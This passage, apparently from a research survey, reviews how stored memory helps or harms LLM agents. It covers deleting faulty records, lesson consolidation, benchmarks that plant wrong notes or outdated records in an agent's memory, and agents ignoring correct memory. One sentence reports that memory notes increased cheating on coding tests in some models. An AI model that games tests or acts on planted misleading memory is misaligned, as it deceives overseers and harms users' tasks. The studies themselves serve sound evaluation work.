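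Under the second rule, once the system has retrieved a record about five times, it averages the agent's scores on the tasks where the agent received that record and deletes the record if the average is too low. This raised success by 0.9 to 4.3 points when the scores came from the answer key. Inaccurate scores, however, can cause the system to delete good records as well as add bad ones. When the scores came from a language model, the same rule reduced CIC-IoT Agent's success from 60.7% to 53.1% and AgentDriver's from 37.0% to 34.0%.

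(The formula for the combined policy would delete a record only if it failed both tests. The paper's description and the small stores in the last row fit a policy that deletes a record for failing either.)

The results-based rule also revealed an exception to experience following. On EHRAgent, the records it deleted had matched their new tasks about as well as the records it kept, but the agent's code resembled the deleted records much less. The 2025 paper calls this misaligned experience replay. In the peer-reviewed version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term for runs that seem correct but are unhelpful or misleading as examples. Such runs would pass a check at the time of storage, so they propose using results on later tasks as "free quality labels" for the store. This avoids extra labeling work only if those later tasks are already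 being evaluated reliably.

### Errors that return in new lessons

Deleting a faulty record might not be enough if the system also extracts lessons from past runs. Suppose the shop's agent has stored the rule "subtract five hours from every timestamp", and a developer deletes it. The store still contains logs of runs that followed the rule, and a language model that extracts lessons from those logs may write the same rule again.

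Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish two effects here. An error propagates when the agent retrieves a faulty lesson and acts on it. It reproduces when the resulting trajectory leads a model to write a new lesson with the same error. They write the second route as a chain:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \longrightarrow e_j \longrightarrow H \longrightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

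The old lesson s_parent influences trajectory e_j, which is added to the records H. A model later uses H to write the new lesson s_candidate. If s_parent is deleted after it has influenced e_j, e_j is still added to H, so the old lesson can still influence the new one.

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. For each task, it either gives the agent past trajectories unchanged or has a model turn them into guidance, which it discards after the task. The guidance can describe actions to imitate, a higher-level plan or mistakes to avoid. The system chooses among these options by how well each worked on similar tasks, with a penalty for extra model calls and a bonus for options it has tried less often.

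Wang and colleagues compared this design with three kinds of permanent store on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text environment), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments, also in text). They put each of three models through ten rounds of memory updates and measured success on held-out tasks. The averages below cover all nine pairings of model and benchmark.

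| What the agent kept | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct, a standard agent loop) | 40.6 |
| Trajectories | 53.5 |
| Lessons | 49.0 |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3 |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9 |

Adding lessons to a store of trajectories lowered success in seven of the nine pairings. With Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, success fell from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the model's 9.4% with no memory. The two exceptions were Gemma-4-31B-it on WebShop and on ScienceWorld. Part of the harm may come from lessons taking up space in the context window that would otherwise go to trajectories.

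Anti-Persistence beat plain trajectories in all nine pairings, but this does not establish that it works by stopping errors from reproducing. It also differs from a permanent store of lessons in that it writes guidance for the task at hand and can write none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still spread indirectly, because a trajectory shaped by bad temporary guidance stays in the store. Their more direct evidence is an association between earlier and later lessons, which they describe only as consistent with error reproduction.

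### Rewriting the same lessons repeatedly

Lessons can also go wrong when every run behind them was correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied consolidation, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites stored experience into general lessons. Their clearest test used 19 ARC-AGI problems, which are grid puzzles whose rule the solver has to infer from examples. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then had it build lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles, updating the store after each one. By the tenth round its accuracy had fallen to 52.6%. When it consolidated all the solutions in a single update instead, accuracy stayed at 100%. (The paper's abstract puts the failure rate at 54%, but the results section gives 54% as the accuracy.)

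The 19 puzzles exaggerate the drop, because the researchers chose ones the model had solved without memory, and some of those successes were probably lucky. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. Selecting puzzles this way still inflates the no-memory figure, but it cannot explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth.

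They then varied what the model could see and do at each update. These runs used GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI puzzles, and the accuracies were measured after 400 steps.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Read, rewrite, delete and add lessons | 43.2 |
| Read old lessons and add new ones | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
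| Keep the raw trajectories, with no lessons | 76.6 |

Preventing the model from rewriting lessons, while still letting it delete them, raised the score by 20.8 points. Among the versions that could only add lessons, hiding the old lessons raised the score by 20.0 points, which suggests that early mistakes were shaping later lessons. The best version that wrote lessons still scored 6.6 points lower than the raw trajectories, so the model lost some information the first time it condensed them.

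Some lessons no longer included the conditions under which they applied. In ALFWorld, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent on tasks where it also had to clean the object. In WebShop, one stored workflow steered the agent towards clicking through more pages of results instead of buying the item. Removing that workflow raised the success rate, which is direct evidence that the workflow affected what the agent did.

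Stronger models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their own memory inside a coding agent, and all four improved at first and later declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above where it began. Measuring from the peak of a noisy curve exaggerates the decline, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished 10 points below their scores without memory.

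### When raw records are safer

Zhang and colleagues also compared four ways of writing lessons with putting past trajectories in the context window. They tested up to four models on ALFWorld and AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. Including all the trajectories beat using lessons in 25 of 28 comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of ALFWorld tasks without memory, 58 to 85% with lessons and 90% with all the trajectories. Two of the three exceptions involved Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, where the best set of lessons scored 74% and the trajectories 66%.

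In a further test on ARC-AGI puzzles, the agent could keep raw solutions, delete them or consolidate them into lessons. It mostly kept them and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps, it generally solved more puzzles than an agent that had to consolidate at every step and could not carry raw solutions forward. It did no worse when it could not write lessons. When the solver could read only the lessons, accuracy fell to the level without memory.

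Xiong and colleagues found that storing every raw run can be worse than storing nothing new. Their result probably differs from Zhang and colleagues' because of what was stored. Xiong and colleagues' agents saved their own mistakes and later retrieved them as examples to imitate, whereas most of the raw records in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons were expert demonstrations, correct solutions or successful runs. In the 400-step test, the agent did learn from its own attempts, but it could also delete them.

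## When the retrieved memory is wrong for the task

*STRATA* (2026) describes a severe case from a family of ScienceWorld tasks about finding living things. A memory system retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal. The agent followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. An agent without memory solved the task.

Such cases don't show how often agents follow wrong notes, and neither do counts based only on failed runs. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, agents with memory failed some tasks they consistently solved without it, and 52% of those failures traced to a stored item the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. That figure leaves out every run in which an agent rejected a wrong item, or followed it and still succeeded. To count those runs too, researchers have to choose the note themselves and compare each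 run with the same agent's run without it. A 2026 study of web-browsing agents did this and named its main finding the "compliance trap".

### A right note, a wrong note and no note

The study uses WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites: a shop, the shop's administration panel, a forum, a code repository and an encyclopedia. For each of 77 tasks, the researchers wrote a helpful note and a conflicting one by hand. When the task is to review a product, the helpful note directs the agent to the product's page, where it can open the review form. The conflicting note directs it to a "My Reviews" section of the account dashboard and warns that the form on the product page often fails to load. The two kinds of note use the same headings, refer to real parts of the site, and average 619 and 622 characters.

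A third note controls for the effect of extra text. It is helpful for a different task on the same site, such as changing a delivery address.

The researchers paired each run that included a note with a run of the same model on the same task without one. They had the models always choose the most probable next token, so repeating a run should produce almost identical actions. This removes most of the run-to-run noise that complicated the success rates in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

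The notes arrived on one of three schedules. With early delivery, the model saw the note only at the first step. With persistent delivery, it saw the note at every step, up to the limit of 15. With late delivery, it first saw the note partway through the task.

### From the first action to the final result

The study tracks a note's influence through three stages. *Entry* is whether the agent's first action after reading the note follows the note instead of the path it took without one. *Propagation* is whether that change stays local or alters the rest of the run. *Recovery* is whether the agent later returns to actions like those of its no-memory run.

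Agents adopted conflicting notes, which were wrong for the task, more often than helpful ones. On tasks where the no-memory run had not committed strongly to any strategy, they adopted the conflicting note 86.1% of the time and the helpful note 54.6%, averaged over four models. This doesn't mean the models preferred bad advice, because the helpful notes were often redundant, while the conflicting notes always recommended something new. On tasks where the agent already had a strong preference, the rates were much closer, at 42.9% for conflicting notes and 34.9% for helpful ones.

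Repeating the wrong note made it more harmful. Persistent delivery reduced Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 1.2 times as much as early delivery did, and Qwen3.5-27B's by 2.4 times as much. The reported ratio for Gemma-4-26B is 4.8, but that model lost only 4.5 percentage points under persistent delivery, so the ratio comes from dividing by a very small early-delivery loss. On both Qwen models, a wrong note delivered late reduced success by about two thirds as much as one delivered early.

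Model families differed in how often their runs returned to the path taken without memory after leaving it. With a persistent wrong note, about 13% of the Qwen models' runs that left this path later rejoined it, compared with 28 to 40% with a persistent helpful note. The two Gemma-4 models' runs rejoined it 31 to 32% of the time with the wrong note, slightly more often than with the helpful one.

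### How often agents complied and what it cost

The study's compliance rate covers the first action under persistent delivery of the conflicting note. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, compared this action with the note and with the agent's first action in the no-memory run. It counted the agent as complying if the action plausibly carried out the note's first recommendation and was closer to the note than the no-memory action was. (Gemini-3-Flash was also one of the five agents under test.) If 𝒞 is the set of tasks on which the agent complied and n is the number of tasks, then

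$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{n}, \qquad \text{damage per compliance} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\left(y_i^{0}-y_i^{c}\right)$$

y is 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 if it fails. The superscript 0 marks the run without memory, and c marks the run with the conflicting note. Both runs cover the same tasks, which matters because an agent may follow the note more readily on tasks it finds hard. Comparing its success on those tasks with its average on all tasks would then exaggerate the damage.

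| Model | Tasks | Complied | Success on those tasks without memory | Success with the wrong note | Damage per compliance, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 75 | 47 (63%) | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 67 | 42 (63%) | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77 | 53 (69%) | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75 | 54 (72%) | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
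| Qwen3.5-27B | 77 | 51 (66%) | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

For example, Qwen3.5-27B complied on 51 of 77 tasks. It completed 25 of those 51 without memory and 12 with the wrong note, a net loss of 13 tasks, which is the 25.5 points in the table (13/51). Across all 77 tasks, its success fell by 20.8 points, or 16 tasks, so the other 26 tasks account for a net loss of three. Some of that loss may also be due to the note, because the judge looked only at the first action and the agent could still follow the note later.

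For the same reason, damage per compliance measures the note's whole effect on the run in tasks where the first action complied, not just the effect of one wrong click. The agent saw the note at every step.

Most of the harm came from the content of the wrong notes. The control note for another task changed success by +1.3 points on Qwen3.5-9B, −2.6 on Qwen3.5-27B and +4.5 on Gemma-4-26B. The conflicting note lowered it by 9.1, 20.8 and 4.5 points, respectively.

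These rates don't estimate how often wrong memories mislead agents in ordinary use. The researchers started with 684 WebArena tasks and kept the 77 on which an early note, right or wrong, had changed the result for at least one of the two Qwen models. That selection inflates the effects, probably most for those two models. The researchers also designed the conflicting notes to be plausible and executable, and included one in every run.

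The study also tested notes that the system had generated and retrieved itself, on all 684 tasks. Across three ways of writing the notes, success changed by −1.9 to −1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by +0.7 to +1.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B. A stricter filter on which notes to deliver did not help either model. Gains and losses may cancel out in these averages, as they did in *MemDev-Bench*. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined tasks that coding agents solved without memory but failed with it. It found that agents fixated on notes that only superficially resembled the task, and that notes about checking work led agents to trust superficial checks and miss requirements.

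### MemTrapBench

The researchers built a second set of 231 browser tasks, MemTrapBench, and fixed the notes before testing any model so that they would not choose tasks by their results. (An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *MemTrapBench* (2026), compares the answers models give under five memory strategies.) Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the tasks and notes, and people reviewed them. The tasks fall into four families according to the kind of mistake the wrong note encourages.

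- *Decoy*: the note recommends a prominent shortcut. In one task, it tells the agent to click an orange "Refund" button straight away, when the agent first has to choose where the refund should go.
- *Uptake*: the note recommends a plausible but wrong method. It suggests turning on two-factor login for all users, when the task concerns administrators only.
- *Grounding*: the note directs the agent to information that does not answer the question. It recommends reading a customer's order total from a dashboard that doesn't separate the fourth quarter from the rest of the year.
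- *Override*: the site objects to the wrong action. The note tells the agent to close an issue without choosing a label, and the site returns an error that the agent has to take into account.

The table shows each model's percentage success rate without memory and, in brackets, the change in percentage points when the wrong note was present at every step.

| Family | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-26B | Gemini-3-Flash |
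|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 24.2 (−24.2) | 35.5 (−35.5) | 25.8 (−25.8) | 53.2 (−43.5) |
| Uptake | 3.6 (0.0) | 26.8 (−21.4) | 16.1 (−10.7) | 35.7 (−19.6) |
| Grounding | 0.0 (0.0) | 1.8 (−1.8) | 1.8 (−1.8) | 17.5 (−15.8) |
| Override | 14.3 (−12.5) | 25.0 (−25.0) | 3.6 (−3.6) | 23.2 (−23.2) |
| All 231 tasks | 10.8 (−9.5) | 22.5 (−21.2) | 12.1 (−10.8) | 32.9 (−26.0) |

On the decoy tasks, the wrong note reduced success to zero for three of the four models. The small losses on grounding tasks are weak evidence that the models resist wrong notes, since those three models could hardly solve the tasks anyway. Helpful notes raised success on grounding tasks by 58 to 74 points because they contained the missing value. Over the whole benchmark, helpful notes added 25.5 to 30.7 points, while control notes for other tasks changed success by at most 2.6 points in either direction.

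First actions explain less here than on WebArena. The wrong note changed the first action in only 0.4 to 7.8% of runs on the three open-weight models (the two Qwens and Gemma), because the notes describe a strategy the agent can use only once it reaches the right page. By the end, 68 to 72% of runs had diverged. The study reports damage of 10.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B (5.4 to 15.7) and 26.6 for Qwen3.5-27B (19.6 to 33.5). It describes these figures as covering runs whose first action differed, but they match its counts of runs that diverged at any point, so they aren't directly comparable with the WebArena table.

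Between 45 and 61% of runs with the wrong note later returned to actions resembling those in the no-memory run, but this seldom led to success. The success rate was 1.3% for all three open-weight models. One reason is that some actions, such as submitting a form with the wrong value, can't be undone. Another is that the no-memory runs usually failed on these tasks too.

A further experiment used 32 decoy tasks to test whether a wrong note does harm only if the agent can carry it out. Qwen3.5-27B completed 65.6% of these tasks without memory and 12.5% with the wrong note. Its success rate rose to 40.6% when the researchers replaced the button names, colors and positions in the note with ones that did not exist on the page, and to 31.2% when they kept the original details but added three wrong notes for similar tasks. With both changes it was 62.5%, close to the rate without memory. Gemma-4-26B's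 success rate rose from 18.8% to 34.4% when the details were replaced, but adding the other notes made no difference unless the details were replaced too.

Moving the wrong note from the system prompt to the bottom of each page description changed the performance loss it caused by at most 0.5 points on the three open-weight models. The same move cut the benefit of helpful notes by 4 to 16 points. Prominent placement therefore seems to increase the benefit of good advice more than the harm of bad advice, at least when the advice is present at every step.

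The researchers argue that the damage builds up only in long tasks. On MiniWoB++, a benchmark of browser tasks that take two or three steps, persistent wrong notes changed success by −2.9 to +3.9 points. That comparison used only 12 tasks, which differ from the longer ones in much more than length.

### Whether stronger agents lose more

The study's broader claim is that agents follow wrong notes at similar rates whatever their ability, and then fall to similarly low success rates, so stronger agents lose more. Much of this difference is arithmetic when losses are measured in percentage points. Suppose one agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and another solves 20. If a wrong note ruins 80% of each agent's successes, the first loses 40 tasks and the second loses 16, even though the proportional damage is the same.

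MemTrapBench fits this explanation closely. The wrong note eliminated 88% of Qwen3.5-9B's successes, 89% of Gemma-4-26B's and 94% of Qwen3.5-27B's. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest success rate without memory and lost the most percentage points, but it lost the smallest share of its successes, 79%. It still solved more tasks with the wrong note than the other models did.

On WebArena, the share also rose. On the tasks where they complied, the five models, in the table's order, had net losses of 1 success out of 11, 3 out of 16, 5 out of 14, 10 out of 25 and 13 out of 25. Having more successes to lose cannot explain a rising share. The counts are small, however, and the order does not match ability exactly, since Gemma-4-26B started well above Qwen3.5-9B and lost less. The model with the largest loss was also one of the two whose results determined which tasks were included.

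The intervals for the three smallest losses include zero, but they also extend to losses of 14.9 to 22.6 points, so these models may have suffered substantial harm. The gap between the two Qwen models is 16.1 points, with an interval of roughly −3 to 35 if their estimates are treated as independent. Only the pairs of models furthest apart in the table differ clearly. With about 75 tasks per model, each compliance rate is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction, so the rates described as "similar" could differ moderately.

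A better test compares models that start from the same success rate. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, did this for agents that pass work to a sub-agent. They gave the sub-agent the evidence for a counting task, a correct earlier conclusion and 32 copies of an outdated one. They adjusted the difficulty so that Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B were both about 86% accurate with the evidence alone. Adding the conclusions still affected them differently, lowering the smaller model's accuracy by 9 points and raising the larger model's by 14. When the smaller model and Qwen3-8B both started at about 70%, the smaller model lost 12 points and Qwen3-8B gained 27.

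In that experiment, the stronger models rarely adopted the outdated conclusion, which seems to conflict with the steady compliance rates on WebArena. The difference may be that these models could also read the correct conclusion. When Hu and Ramachandran removed it and left only the evidence and the outdated copies, all four models they tested followed the outdated conclusion in 69 to 97% of cases (94% for Qwen3-8B). The web agents likewise had no second note to compare with the wrong one and could only check it against the site.

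Recent frontier models also differ widely in how well they resist bad advice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added misleading suggestions to users' requests. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 67.9% without the suggestions. With them, Gemini fell to 36.0% and Claude to 61.7%. This gap is only indirect evidence about memory, because different models wrote the suggestions for the two agents and a user's suggestion may have more authority than a stored note. Still, Claude's result shows that a model that scores well without bad advice need not do much worse with it.

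Other results on model ability are mixed. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), larger Qwen3 base models were generally less resistant to misleading examples. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that notes from harmless tasks increased cheating on coding tests more in stronger Sonnet and Opus models, but hardly at all in Fable-5. Results were also mixed within the compliance-trap study, on 611 WebArena tasks with ordinary retrieved notes. The notes lowered the score of the largest of three Gemma-3 models by 3.4 points and raised the smallest model's by 1.0, whereas the larger Qwen3.5 model gained 1.7 points and the smaller one lost 2.0.

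Even a relevant note can make a strong agent perform worse. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave five coding models short summaries of related bug fixes. The three models that solved at most 31.3% of tasks unaided gained 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. The two that solved more than 47% unaided did worse with the summaries, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Supplying the summary that the benchmark labeled as related did not reverse the pattern. Each model attempted the 99 tasks only once per condition, so a difference of a few tasks could easily be chance, but the pattern resembles the one in *VibeMemBench*.

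### Delivering the note only after a failure

If retrieved memory mostly causes failures on tasks the agent would otherwise have solved, one remedy is to let the agent try without memory first. The compliance-trap study tested this by delivering a helpful note only when the first attempt had failed. On MemTrapBench, Qwen3.5-27B completed 22.5% of tasks without memory, 53.2% with the helpful note always present, and 53.7% when the note came only after a failed first attempt. A second attempt without a note raised completion only to 25.1%, so most of the gain came from the note's content. On the 77 WebArena tasks, the same model completed 41.6% with the note always present and 50.6% when it came only after a failure.

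The experiment did not include wrong notes on the second attempt. But the agent received notes only after failing the first attempt, so a wrong note could not have spoiled a task it had already completed. The method needs a reliable signal that the first attempt failed, which the benchmark provides but most users' tasks do not. It also assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting harm, but a refund sent to the wrong account, for example, may be hard to reverse.

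The researchers also tried the simpler measure of putting a warning before the note, telling the agent to verify the advice before acting. With Qwen3.5-27B on MemTrapBench, the warning reduced the damage from wrong notes by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the benefit from helpful ones by 11.0 points.

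## When agents ignore memory they could use

Agents also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a correct and relevant note. Xu and colleagues' coding agent made no visible use of more than half of the relevant items it received, but this finding comes from reading finished runs. Zhao and colleagues tested four memory systems more directly by changing the stored text and running the agent again.

### Altering the experience

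Zhao and colleagues define experience faithfulness as how much an agent's behavior depends causally on the experience it receives. If altering the experience changes the behavior significantly, the agent counts as faithful. By this definition, an agent that copies a bad example is faithful to it, even though it fails the task.

They altered raw and condensed experience separately:

| Alteration | Raw experience | Condensed experience |
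|---|---|---|
| Removal | The whole section disappears | The whole section disappears |
| Empty | The heading stays without the trajectories | The heading stays without the lessons |
| Shuffle | The steps appear in random order | Not used |
| Irrelevant | Trajectories from unrelated tasks | Statements with no bearing on the task |
| Corrupt | Not used | Error markers replace some of the words |
| Filler | Not used | Strings of symbols replace the text |

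The experiments cover 13 models and nine sets of tasks, though no memory system ran on all of them.

| Memory system | What the agent receives | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Successful trajectories and lessons from a fixed store | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven Qwen3 models | HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia), ALFWorld, WebShop |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Similar past problems with their answers, and notes that it updates as it works | GPT-4o | Graduate science, engineering, competition mathematics, arithmetic puzzles |
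| ReasoningBank | Lessons only | Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Pro, two Qwen3 models | WebArena |
| G-Memory | Curated trajectories, a team of agents' own trajectories, and lessons | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B | FEVER (checking claims), ALFWorld |

Removing or altering the raw trajectories lowered success substantially on most tasks, but most changes to the lessons made little difference. The paper shows most of the results only in charts, but it gives some numbers for G-Memory on ALFWorld's 134 household tasks. The task counts below are calculated from the percentages.

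| Model | Alteration | Tasks solved | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 105 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Own trajectories emptied | 96 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Curated trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 64 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with symbols | 104 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 101 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Own trajectories shuffled | 63 | 47.0 |

Qwen3-235B solved one fewer task when symbols replaced every lesson. With ExpeL on HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with intact lessons and 47 to 56% with altered ones. This test has only 100 questions, so differences of that size could be due to chance, but a modest benefit from the lessons could also go undetected.

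Raw trajectories might draw attention away from the lessons. ReasoningBank provides a test of this because its agents receive no trajectories. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or symbols left success about the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit comes from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. This doesn't hold generally, since irrelevant sentences slightly lowered success in *VibeMemBench*.

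Altering the lessons had little effect across six Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, although success rose with size. In ExpeL, each model writes its own lessons, so the larger models should have had better ones to follow.

### Three proposed causes

The first reason Zhao and colleagues give is that the lessons are often vague or don't fit the current task. One ExpeL lesson, for example, is to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, which a capable model might do anyway.

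One study examined WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. The failures fell into three groups: the lesson distracted the agent from the user's goal, the agent relied on a wrong assumption about the site, or the agent reached a conclusion too early. Distraction accounted for 61 to 87% of these failures with the two Qwen3 models, depending on the site. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, it accounted for 19 to 45%, and half of the failures on map tasks were premature conclusions.

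In one case, a user asked how much refund to expect for a canceled order, including shipping. One of the agent's lessons advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson, didn't open the order, and reported $2,126.32 from the wrong order. Without the lessons, it opened the right order and found $350.42 for the goods and $15.00 for shipping, a total of $365.42.

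The second proposed cause is a bias within the model towards the text of the current task. Zhao and colleagues divided the prompt into system instructions, lessons, raw trajectories and the current trajectory, and estimated how much each part contributed to the model's output. They start from this score for attention head h in layer l:

$$IG_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^{T} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

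A holds the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token when it processes another. 𝓛 is the loss, which is higher when the model gives an output a lower probability, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. An input token scores highly when the model attends to it strongly and a small change in that attention would change the loss. Averaging over the tokens in each part stops long parts from scoring highly just because they are long. For long prompts, the score is an approximation that takes less computation and is based on the gradient at each token's embedding.

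With ExpeL on ALFWorld, the lessons scored low in every layer, whether they were intact, corrupted or irrelevant. Raw trajectories had moderate, steady scores, and the current trajectory dominated the later layers. Qwen3 models of several sizes showed the same pattern.

These scores are weaker evidence than the reruns. They cover only the prompt before the agent's final action, so they would miss a lesson that determined where the agent looked at step 2. A gradient also measures the effect of a tiny change in the text, which can differ from the effect of deleting a sentence. Averaging the scores over a block of lessons may hide one decisive line.

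The third proposed cause is that some tasks need no stored experience. On two sets of multi-step factual questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62% and 48% with ExpeL's memory intact. Across seven alterations to the trajectories or lessons, it scored 63 to 65% on the first set and 43 to 47% on the second. An agent may ignore memory on such tasks without losing anything, so these results aren't evidence of a fault.

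### What unchanged success can hide

Experience faithfulness is defined in terms of behavior, but the main experiments measure success rates. Gains and losses can cancel out, as in *MemDev-Bench*, so an unchanged success rate doesn't show that the agent ignored the lessons.

The error table from Zhao and colleagues suggests that something like this happened. It gives percentages without totals, but those for Gemini-2.5-Flash imply at least 31, 22, 15 and 16 failures on the four groups of tasks. So on at least 84 of 584 tasks, the agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. Its overall success rate was higher with lessons, so it must have gained more tasks than it lost, assuming the table covers the same runs. Chance probably explains some of these reversals, but the refund case shows an agent naming a lesson and acting on it.

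The alterations also differ in how much harm they could do. Corrupted lessons may still be readable. If an error marker replaced "timestamp" in the shop's lesson, the agent could still work out that it should convert to local time before taking the date. The irrelevant lessons in the paper's example are harmless remarks about literature and art. But an irrelevant trajectory is a worked example of the wrong behavior, and an agent that imitates it may do worse than one with no example. A lesson that was clear, relevant and wrong would be more comparable to such a trajectory, and web agents in the compliance-trap study often followed advice of that kind.

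In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Zhao and colleagues write that agents "frequently ignore or misuse" summarized experience. "Ignore or misuse" fits the evidence better than "ignore" alone, because the experiments show that the lessons' content added little to success on average, but they don't show how often it changed what the agents did.

### Correct values that agents don't use

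Tracing exact values avoids part of this problem. Mishra and Mishra define the ignore rate over episodes in which every value the task required was present in the delivered memory:

$$\text{ignore rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{episodes in which the agent used every required value in its tool calls}}{\text{episodes in which memory contained every required value}}$$

In the test described earlier, gpt-4.1-mini acted on the latest value in 30 of 55 such episodes, an ignore rate of 0.45. The true rate may be slightly lower because the automatic check missed some uses. An earlier version that searched by keywords instead of embeddings had a rate of 0.53, so better search barely changed it.

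Many of these agents did take memory into account, but search often returned the old value next to the new one, with nothing to show which was current. In the transcripts, agents chose the old value, averaged the two, or asked the user. Memory systems that replaced old values when they stored new ones did much better. The table gives gpt-4.1-mini's success rates on tasks that required the latest value.

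| What the agent received | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results from past sessions | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| A summary rewritten after each session | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A list of facts with old values overwritten | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Newer models had the same difficulty, though less severely. On the customer-support tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time with search results and every time with the summary or the list of facts.

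Agents also ignored facts when no value had changed. When a task required several facts, agents with full transcripts of earlier sessions left at least one unused in up to half of the episodes. They tended to act only on the facts closest to the wording of the task.

Mishra and Mishra also planted outdated records in the memory store. They measured stale-memory harm as the success rate with clean memory minus the success rate with corrupted memory. In customer support, at a corruption rate of 0.3, harm reached 25 points for a system that combined search results with a list of facts. With the list alone, success fell by 20 points, but that drop was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Records that contradicted the truth or merely distracted the agent had small effects that could be due to chance.

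An agent may also have good reason not to use a remembered value. When given full transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 75% of the customer-support tasks with changed facts, while the three models in the main experiment always succeeded. Opus quoted the remembered refund amounts but declined to pay them, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. It asked for a supervisor's approval instead, which the benchmark counts as a failure but a shop might prefer.

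### Remembering a preference without applying it

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested separately whether a model recalls a user's preference and whether it acts on that preference. The Know test asks about the preference directly, with questions such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test sets a task where the preference matters but isn't mentioned, such as planning and packing for a spring picnic. The researchers ran the tests in separate sessions so that answering one could not remind the model of the preference during the other.

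The study tests 16 systems on 1,000 preferences from 50 synthetic users. For each preference, the researchers wrote three versions of an earlier conversation. In the case of a pollen allergy, for example, the user states it outright, reveals it in an email they want polished, or describes sneezing on windy days among blossoms. A response passes the Act test if GPT-5 judges that it reflects the preference better than the same model's response without memory. The utilization rate is the share of preferences passing the Know test that also pass the Act test.

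When users stated their preferences outright and the whole history was in the context window, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but applied only 37.9% of those it recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and applied 71.9% of those. Systems applied recalled health preferences least often, followed by emotional ones, even though they recalled the emotional ones best. To use the fact that someone has a pollen allergy, a model has to connect it to a park in spring, whereas a stated taste for Thai food leads more directly to a restaurant.

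The form of the memory also mattered. GPT-4o-mini's utilization rate was 16.3% with the full history and 54.6% with Mem0's extracted facts. Condensed text worked better than the raw record here, at least for a small model and facts about a user.

The Act test measures use imperfectly. When users revealed preferences only in passing, GPT-4o-mini passed 14.4% of the Act tests but 9.1% of the Know tests, so some of its Act passes must have come from luck or from information the Know test failed to draw out. A response that uses memory may also fail the Act test. If the model without memory happens to suggest an indoor picnic, a response that takes the allergy into account may look no better.

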